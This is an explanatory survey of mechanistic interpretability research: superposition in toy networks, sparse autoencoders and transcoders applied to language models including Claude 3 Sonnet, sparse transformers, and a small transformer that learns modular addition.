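The smallest case, with two features and one hidden dimension, can be worked out by hand. The arithmetic below treats both features as equally important. It uses the set-up of Elhage and colleagues but does not come from their paper.

The two features can share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If the input is (0.8, 0), h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which match the input. If the input is (0.8, 0.3), h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, each 0.3 too low.

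Errors therefore occur only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, and there are two outputs, so the expected error is p² × 2/6 = p²/3.

The other option is to give the whole dimension to the first feature and always guess the mean, p/2, for the second. This recovers the first feature exactly. The expected error on the second is its variance, the average square minus the square of the average, which is p/3 − p²/4.

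| Probability that a feature is active | Error when both share | Error when one is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
| 0.2 | 0.0133 | 0.0567 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.1042 |
| 0.8 | 0.2133 | 0.1067 |

Sharing is the better of these two solutions whenever p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.05, its error is about 19 times smaller. This advantage depends on the ReLU. Without it, the input (0.8, 0) would give −0.8 for the second feature, and sharing would have an expected error of 2p/3. At p = 0.05 that is 0.033, roughly twice the error from dropping a feature.

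Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved this case exactly for a network without biases. When features are common and both are important, he found another solution with two similar weights of about 0.71, so the network outputs the average of the two features for both. With equal importance, the expected error of exact averaging is again p/3 − p²/4, so sharing also has a lower error when p is below 4/7. But McGrath found that the best weights often differ somewhat from these values, so 4/7 is not exactly where a trained network would switch.

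### When a feature is stored and when it is dropped

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension, varying the probability that features were active from 1 down to 0.01 and the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. Depending on these conditions, the network represented only the first feature, both features in superposition, or only the second.

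The same arithmetic gives an approximate border. If the second feature has importance r, at most 1, then sharing beats dropping it when

p < 4r / (2 + 5r)

With r = 1 this is 4/7 again, and with r = 0.1 it is 0.16. A less important feature has to be rarer to be worth storing, because storing it also adds errors to the more important one.

The researchers called the border a phase change. Each arrangement has its own curve of error against p, and where two curves cross, the best arrangement switches abruptly from one to the other. In McGrath's exact solution, however, the best weights change smoothly in part of the diagram. Elhage and colleagues still took the sharp borders as a hopeful sign that every model might have some regime with no superposition. The difficulty would be giving up the benefits of superposition, which they expected to be large for language models.

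For larger networks, they looked at inputs with just one active feature, which are the most common inputs with any activity when features are very rare. If that feature has the value 1, the error summed over all features is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the error from failing to reproduce the active feature. The second is interference, the false signal that an active feature i produces in the output for another feature j. Any overlap between two directions would add to the error without the ReLU, but the ReLU removes the error from negative overlaps and lets a negative bias cancel small positive ones.

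### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When all features are independent, equally frequent and equally important, the best arrangement spreads their directions out as evenly as possible. This resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons on a sphere settle when they repel one another. When five features form a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. A feature at full strength adds 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) to the signal for each neighbour and −0.81 to the signal for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and the network learns a slightly negative bias to reduce the positive ones.

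To see which arrangements form in larger networks, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store up to 400 features in 30 dimensions and calculated how much of a dimension each feature got:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and one in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The researchers expected a smooth spread of values, but the scores clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a shape with eight corners. Each fraction is the number of dimensions a shape occupies divided by its number of corners. The features in the 30-dimensional space had split into small groups that did not interfere with each other.

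This geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" to Elhage and colleagues, who thought it was probably at least partly specific to their toy networks. It depends on all features being alike. When they made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the pentagon first stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed, and the other four features formed two pairs.

Correlations between features also changed the arrangement. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise ended up side by side or merged into one. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions, where they could share a dimension without errors. InceptionV1's pairing of cars with dogs fits this pattern.

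### Computing with shared neurons

The networks described so far only store numbers and read them back. For superposition to explain unreadable MLP neurons, a network also has to compute with overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which could now be anything from −1 to 1. A ReLU network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature:

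|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The researchers trained networks with 40 hidden neurons, enough for the exact method to cover 20 features, on 100 features of decreasing importance. When features were always active, each neuron responded to one feature, and the less important features had no neurons. When each feature was active 1% of the time, some neurons still responded to a single important feature, while others responded to many minor ones. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the networks approximated the function for more than 20 features.

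In one of the smaller networks, the researchers worked out how some shared neurons function. Suppose a neuron takes input from feature A with weight 2 and from feature B with weight −1/2, and sends its output to A with weight 1/2 and to B with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. If B is −1, the activation is 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and a false 0.25 to A's, so the neuron interferes less with A than with B. A second neuron strongly suppresses B's output when A is positive, turning the false 4 into a negative number that the final ReLU sets to zero.

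Interpreting these weights would be hard for someone who didn't know the features. A has nothing to do with B, but the large weight from the neuron to B looks like evidence that A promotes B. Almost three years later, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) returned to this kind of problem with toy models in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. By then they regarded interference weights as a central obstacle to understanding a language model's circuits in general, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example at a time.

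### From the toy networks to real ones

The experiments show that a small ReLU network can store more features than it has dimensions and compute with them, and that training produces this arrangement when features are rare enough. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently confirmed the basic results from an early draft, and the pair at OpenAI reported doing so "with very little fuss". Few results about large models are this easy to check. Redwood also found that the phase diagram looked quite different with other activation functions, so superposition itself is a more robust result than the exact conditions under which it appears.

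Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their main evidence that the results might carry over was that the toy networks matched earlier observations of real ones. In both, readable and polysemantic neurons occur in the same layer. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer. Neurons in the first MLP layer of a language model are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because they distinguish rare cases, such as "die" in English and "die" in German. This match is encouraging but not a strong test, because the researchers knew about polysemantic neurons before they designed the toy networks, and nobody had measured how rare the features were.

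The argument also requires that real features be rare, correspond to directions, and be roughly independent. Rarity is the most plausible of these assumptions. Most tokens have nothing to do with any given person, and language models store information about people who are mentioned less than once in a million tokens.

The number of features a layer can represent depends heavily on how rarely they are active. A network can't use all the nearly perpendicular directions if many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues adapted a theorem from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It implies that if each feature is active with a fixed probability p, the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The number of features per dimension is at most a constant divided by −p ln p. Lowering p from 0.05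 to 0.001 raises that limit about 22 times.

The second assumption, that features are directions, passed an unusually risky test in a transformer trained on random legal games of Othello. Other researchers had recovered the board position from its activations with a small neural network, but a linear method failed, which looked like evidence against the assumption. Olah suggested that the model might represent a different set of features linearly. Neel Nanda reports in a comment added to *Toy Models of Superposition* that he then found them. The model recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white, and a linear method could read this easily. When Nanda edited the activations along these directions, the model played legal moves for the altered board.

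Olah's prediction could have failed, so its success is good evidence. But the model was another toy, trained on artificial games. The episode also shows that the assumption is flexible, because if a linear method fails to find a feature, a defender can always propose different features.

### Deriving scaling laws from superposition

A more ambitious test of the toy model is to use it to predict something about language models that it was not designed to explain. Larger language models have lower loss, and the loss falls along a regular curve called a neural scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tried to derive this curve from superposition.

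One study gave the features in Elhage and colleagues' toy model different frequencies and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how strongly training shrinks or enlarges the weights. With weak superposition, the network stores the most common features and ignores the others, so its loss depends on how often the ignored features occur. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m^(α−1), where m is the width of the hidden layer. With other frequency patterns, the loss may not follow a power law.

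With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between the features' directions. When many directions spread out evenly in m dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. The loss then falls in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of distributions of feature frequency, so doubling the width m halves the loss.

Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They also split each model's loss into a part that shrinks with width and a part that does not, which includes the unpredictability of text. The first part fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty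 of 0.04 in the exponent. At that rate, doubling the width removes 47% of it, compared with the predicted 50%. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so under weak superposition the loss would be expected to fall much more slowly.

The exponent is more informative than the overlaps, because completely random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Overlap is also unavoidable when a model represents 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions. The overlap between tokens is therefore little evidence about the abstract features inside the MLP layers, which were the reason for studying superposition.

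The derivation also leaves out the transformer layers, although deeper models improve partly because they process text better. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss from this processing might shrink at a similar rate, but they did not test this. They also did not study why language models have strong superposition without the training rule that enlarged weights in their strong-superposition runs. Their result makes superposition a serious candidate explanation for part of the scaling law, with tokens as the features.

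### Features that occur together

Independence is the least realistic assumption, since words and topics in real text are strongly correlated. Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, kept the toy network but replaced the artificial input with lists of the words in passages from the internet. With these data, interference often helped. If "doctor" and "hospital" tend to appear in the same passages and the network gives them similar directions, each strengthens the signal for the other when both are present. The ReLU can still suppress the false signal when only one is present.

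Elhage and colleagues had seen a simple version of this effect when correlated features ended up side by side. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained, it produced circular arrangements and clusters of words with related meanings. Both occur in real language models, and the standard account of superposition, in which interference is only noise, explains neither. An interpretability method that treats every overlap as noise would therefore discard some of the structure the network had learned.

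### Features that are not single directions

The circular arrangements also raise the question of whether every feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need two or more dimensions. To rule out false positives, they required that no rotation or shift could split a feature into independent parts or into parts that never apply at the same time. Location, for example, is just two ordinary features if latitude and longitude vary independently. Breeds of dog don't count either, because only one applies at a time and each can have its own direction.

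Engels and colleagues found that both models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and do the same with the months. A circle helps with questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, because adding two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. They intervened on these circles and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them for such calculations.

In a proposed revision of superposition, a layer stores many rare features in nearly perpendicular subspaces, each of which may have more than one dimension. This keeps the central idea of the toy model but changes its basic unit, as did the later finding of a continuous loop behind InceptionV1's curve detectors. Every feature in the 2022 networks was one number with one direction, so the input could not include a circular feature.

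Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim disputed part of this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026). A true circle would have meaningful points between Monday and Tuesday, and Engels and colleagues had reported that the time of day moves the representation towards the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Early in the model, they moved the activation at a weekday's name around the circle in equal steps and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. Each step had little effect near any of the seven days but a large effect between them, so the model seemed to treat the circle as seven separate states.

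Mentioning a time of day moved the activation along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the activations clustered around the seven days, with empty space between them.

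The toy networks that formed regular polygons in 2022 had identical, independent features, so the order of the corners was arbitrary. The seven days of the week, represented as separate states in a plane, resemble those polygons more than a continuous ring does, but they are in calendar order. A model that uses this order to calculate dates relies on relations between features, which the toy networks left out.

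## Getting features out of superposition, from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet

The toy networks of 2022 gave a credible reason why MLP neurons are hard to interpret, but no way to interpret them. Anthropic's team could either train language models to have readable neurons or separate the overlapping features after training. It tried readable neurons first and published the attempt in June 2022, three months before *Toy Models of Superposition*.

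### Changing the model

Most large transformers of the time used an activation function in which each neuron's output depends only on its own input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with one that makes neurons compete. They called it SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer, and the function multiplies each entry by the matching entry of softmax(x). Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) give about (2, 0, 2, 0), so large inputs suppress small ones. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. The function therefore preserves a feature that has its own neuron but shrinks one spread thinly over many neurons, which should push training towards one feature per neuron.

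The team trained models with and without SoLU, from one layer up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. At each of five sizes, they drew 60 random neurons from each model. An evaluator who did not know which model a neuron came from spent a minute or two reading passages where it fired strongly. The evaluator marked the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it, a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank, and took it as a reason to test interpretability ideas on the largest models.

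SoLU gave researchers their first real view of the early MLP layers, after considerable effort on ordinary models had produced almost nothing. Many early neurons put split words back together, for example by firing on "ing" when it follows "Trend". Many late neurons help the model write a word out piece by piece. The middle layers contain more abstract neurons, such as one that fires on numbers only when they are counts of people.

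The drawback came from a second change to the model. With SoLU alone, a model performed like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU, which rescales all the activations together. Normalisation turns (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) into the same list. A thinly spread feature that SoLU had shrunk could therefore regain its size at this step, just after the point where the researchers examined the activations.

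One of them checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that far more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after normalisation than before. The check was informal and he knew which examples were which, but the result fits the theory. SoLU had probably made some features easier to read by making others nearly invisible. The team later added a warning to the paper about its measure of success, because a neuron that appears to represent a single feature when it fires strongly may still represent a mixture when it fires weakly.

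By October 2023 the team had given up on this route. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported that they had gone as far as training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, yet many neurons still responded to several unrelated things. Their explanation uses a toy with a single neuron that is either on or off. The input always contains exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, equally often, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time:

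loss = ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The mixed neuron achieves a lower loss. Language models train on this kind of loss, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model fully readable. The argument is convincing for a model with too few neurons but weaker for one with plenty, since four neurons could each represent one feature and bring the loss to zero.

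### How a sparse autoencoder works

The other route leaves the model as it is and uses a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Gorton later applied to InceptionV1, to separate the features. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save the list of activations x at each token.
2. Compute a value for each feature i from x, using a ReLU so that no value is negative: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ). This is the encoder.
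3. Rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their values: x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ. This is the decoder. Each direction dᵢ has length 1.
4. Adjust the vectors e and d and the constants b and c to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, and the researcher sets its weight λ. Suppose the layer has two neurons, b is zero, and the activations at some token are (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild them with one feature per neuron, at values 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. It could also use a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If this combination of activations recurs often in the text, training will tend to find the single feature.

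As a side effect, the penalty always makes the reconstruction slightly too weak. With the single feature, the loss at this token is (5 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 5 − λ/2.

Stronger methods exist for this kind of problem, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An autoencoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

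Training uses only the activations, so the features' effects on the model's predictions can serve as an independent check.

### One layer and 512 neurons

For the first full demonstration, Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They called it the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". The team had made the attention-only models of 2021 readable by multiplying the models' matrices together, but a single MLP layer makes that impossible.

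A small model probably has fewer features, so small autoencoders might find most of them, and the team could train many because each took little compute. The team could also train the transformer on 100 billion tokens, far more text than its size called for, which might give cleaner features. Because the transformer has no further layers, each feature has a nearly linear effect on the scores of the output tokens. The researchers could read this effect from the weights, using the path expansion from the 2021 paper.

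They recognized a drawback to this last advantage. If everything after the MLP layer is nearly linear, features are more likely to be directions in this model than in a deep one, so success here is weaker evidence about other models. They were somewhat reassured that other groups had used autoencoders to find readable features in models with several layers.

The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion saved activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which accounts for only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The feature also raises the scores of tokens that encode Arabic characters. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The neuron most similar to the feature responds to a mixture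 of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

This feature was easy to test because a program can recognise Arabic script. To get a fairer picture, co-author Adam Jermyn scored random features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, which avoids the weakness of the SoLU test. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Automated scoring also favoured features. When Anthropic's language model Claude judged from a written description which tokens a feature or neuron would promote, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

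To check that the features came from the model and not just from the text, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder on the result. They could make little sense of the features it found, except those for single tokens. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start. The activity of a typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with that of its counterpart in the second transformer, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron.

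To measure how much of the MLP layer the features explained, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's loss rose by 21% as much as it would have if they had removed the layer. By this measure, the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and those of the largest autoencoder recovered 94.5%. But an accurate reconstruction can still contain features that people don't understand, and the researchers suspected that some features were still mixtures at low activation.

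The larger autoencoders also raised doubts about what counts as one feature and whether a correct number of features exists. With 512 features, a single one covered base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. With 4,096, there were three. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third, which puzzled the team at first, responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. With still more features, over a hundred responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues concluded that related features clump together, often because they promote similar tokens, and that the evenly spaced directions of the 2022 toy networks had left out "something crucial".

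### Millions of features in a production model

The next problem was the size of the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 features per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters. Training it might cost more than training the language model.

Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model instead of an MLP layer because it is smaller, and so requires less compute, and because they expected it to hold abstract features. Features found there show what the model represents at that depth, but not which layer computed it.

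They trained three autoencoders and counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the autoencoder | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

Some of the dead features may be rare rather than dead. If a feature occurs independently once in 10 million tokens on average, a sample of 10 million tokens will miss it 37% of the time.

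The best-known feature activates on the Golden Gate Bridge's name in several languages and on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

They tested a feature for errors in computer code more thoroughly. It fires on misspelt variable names in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When they held it at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they pushed it to a large negative value, the model gave the output a faulty program would have produced without the bug. Another feature fires on functions that add numbers, even when the addition happens inside a second function. When they held that feature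 at five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

These experiments show that the features affect what the model does, usually in the expected direction. But steering sets features to values far outside their normal range, including negative values that a ReLU feature never takes, so it is weaker evidence of a feature's everyday role. The addition feature's role had other support, because it was among the ten features that contributed most when the model worked through code that adds.

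Labels can also be slightly wrong. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space interview, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic recalled that the team later decided the bridge feature was closer to awe at the bridge's beauty. The feature had passed the team's specificity test, which checks whether the bridge is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble testing whether a feature fires every time its concept is present, and left this largely to future work.

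Much of the model stayed unexplained. Even at the depth where the autoencoders were applied, they left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unaccounted for. The team also found features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but cautioned against reading much into them. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, and having one doesn't mean that the model lies.

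### From a list of features to a circuit

Ameisen compared a list of active features to a brain scan because it shows what came up while the model was answering but not how one thing led to another. Tracing those connections is hard with ordinary sparse autoencoders. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that each feature is usually a combination of very many neurons, each with its own non-linear step. A circuit that follows features through an MLP layer therefore becomes unmanageably large.

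A transcoder avoids this. It has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can take the layer's place. A feature in one transcoder then affects a feature in a later one through weights that stay the same for every input.

Anthropic built on this idea in two papers of March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For a given prompt, the researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoder features and hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on that prompt. Fixing the attention patterns had also made the toy transformers of 2021 linear. The researchers then build an attribution graph. Its nodes are tokens, active features and possible outputs, and its connections show how much one node contributes to another. Extra nodes stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

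In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state as an intermediate step.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and that even the successful cases show only a small part of the mechanism. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can't show why a head attends where it does. Kamath and colleagues later worked on this problem in the same model.

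### How much the one-layer stage contributed

Work on production models reused much of what researchers had learned from small ones. Bricken and colleagues write that toy networks with known features were "crucial" to their early progress, because these were the only networks where they could check whether an autoencoder had found the right features. They learned practical lessons from the one-layer transformer, such as how much data an autoencoder needs and how to revive dead features. Templeton and colleagues then evaluated the features of Claude 3 Sonnet using methods adapted from Bricken and colleagues' paper.

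The one-layer transformer may not have been a necessary step. While Anthropic was working on its model, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and others applied sparse autoencoders to a six-layer language model and found features that were much easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues cite these results as a reason to think their own would generalise. Without the one-layer paper, somebody would probably still have tried the method on larger models, but with less careful evidence that the features were real.

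Anthropic first tried this kind of decomposition on smaller networks, trained on handwritten digits, and gave up on them. The one-layer transformer was easier because its features had a direct and readable effect on the output, an advantage that disappears in a model with many layers. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the team also had to decide how to divide a limited computing budget between more features and longer training, a problem the small model could not have helped with. They solved it by measuring how the loss fell as the budget grew.

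### Do the features help with anything?

By 2025 researchers were asking whether sparse autoencoders were any better than simpler tools at practical tasks. That March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Neel Nanda, published discouraging results from trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. A linear probe, which is a single direction fitted to labelled examples, worked almost perfectly on the model's ordinary activations. Detectors built from a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

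Peng, Movva and colleagues replied a few months later in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe is the natural tool for someone who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, but an autoencoder is useful when nobody knows. The base64 features support this argument, since it is hard to imagine anyone building a probe for base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

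The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. Researchers originally hoped to list everything a model represents, so that an auditor could rule out dangerous mechanisms. A method that finds interesting surprises is useful, but it doesn't show what is absent. If a detector built from features misses harmful requests that are detectable from the raw activations, the features have probably lost some of the relevant information.

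### Back to small models, with sparsity built in

At about the same time, some researchers went back to training small models designed to be readable. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then cut the model down to the parts it needed for a simple task, such as closing a quotation in code with the matching quotation mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss.

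These models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations instead of the weights. Their five-layer model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, or 32 for each dimension of the residual stream, compared with the usual four. At each token, the layer keeps only its eight largest activations and sets the others to zero, which is a stricter constraint than SoLU.

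To measure readability, the researchers had a language model describe a neuron from its strongest examples, then use the description to pick out new passages on which the neuron fires. Average accuracy was 87% for 100 random neurons from the sparse model, 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss, and 67% for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons. Guessing would give 50%. Sparsity therefore made more difference than width. However, the test favours passages on which a neuron fires strongly, a weakness that Anthropic's team had come to regret in its SoLU experiment, so it can't rule out that some neurons respond to a mixture of features when they fire weakly.

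Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. With only 11 neurons left on, it kept 95% of that probability, and with only those 11 turned off, the probability fell to a fifth. Some of the 11 respond to particular words, one tracks the character's hunger, and others promote verbs or "eat". Of 15 further prompts, 14 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the probability, and the median size was 12.

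Twelve neurons is a small number, but this model makes small circuits easier to find. At most 40 neurons are active at each token, eight in each of five layers, so a prompt of ten tokens has at most 400 active neurons to choose from. The researchers also picked prompts on which the model assigned at least 80% probability to one next token. The circuits include only MLP neurons, so they don't show how the attention heads carry the information that Jack is hungry to the end of the sentence. The attention-only models of 2021 left the opposite gap, because they had no MLP layers.

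Because the neurons of this model are known and mostly readable, we can use it to test other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one MLP layer and compared the directions each found with those of the real neurons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder averaged 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47, although the layer's output was exactly the kind of sparse sum that autoencoders assume. The transcoder also did better in every variation they tried. This adds to the doubts about autoencoders and somewhat supports the decision to build attribution graphs from transcoders.

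To test superposition on real text, they trained an ordinary layer with an eighth as many neurons to imitate the same sparse layer. They found that each neuron in the small layer drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron in the small layer combined body parts, expressions of time and two unrelated patterns of verbs and adverbs. The superposition hypothesis predicts such mixing when a model has too few neurons. This result was to be expected, however, since the small layer's only task was to reproduce a larger sparse one.

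Readability reduces efficiency less here than in the weight-sparse models, but the reduction is still substantial. The researchers estimate that going from 64 active neurons to eight requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons for the same loss. Their main model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model, which has no limit on active neurons. They estimated the trade-off from 35 models, all with five layers and trained on the same stories, and they think it suggests that larger readable models are possible.

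They have not built one yet. They say the neurons capture surface patterns, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions, and that abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world are beyond a model of this size.

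## Modular addition: a small transformer understood almost completely

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which Neel Nanda first posted in 2022, reverse engineers a one-layer transformer that only adds two numbers modulo 113. Counting modulo 113 returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock returns to 1 after 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. This is one of the few transformers that researchers have explained almost completely, including the MLP layer. Anthropic's first toy transformers had a simplified architecture and trained on real text. Nanda, who had left Anthropic by 2022, instead kept the MLP layer and simplified the data.

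They chose this task because small networks learn it with a strange delay, and they hoped that knowing the mechanism would explain it.

### A model that learns late

The input has three tokens: the first number, the second number and an equals sign. Each number has its own token, so the model starts training with no information that 5 comes after 4. The residual stream has 128 dimensions, and the single block has four attention heads and 512 neurons. The model has about 227,000 parameters and uses no layer normalisation.

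There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the model on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the test questions, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and called them grokking.

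Training also included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so a model keeps changing even when it already gets the training answers right.

### Adding by rotation

The trained model places the numbers around a circle. Number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The embedding of a contains the coordinates of that point, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and multiples of 113 drop out because they correspond to full turns.

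The model has coordinates, not angles, so it has to combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity gives the score of each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store, so this last step is a weighted sum. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer.

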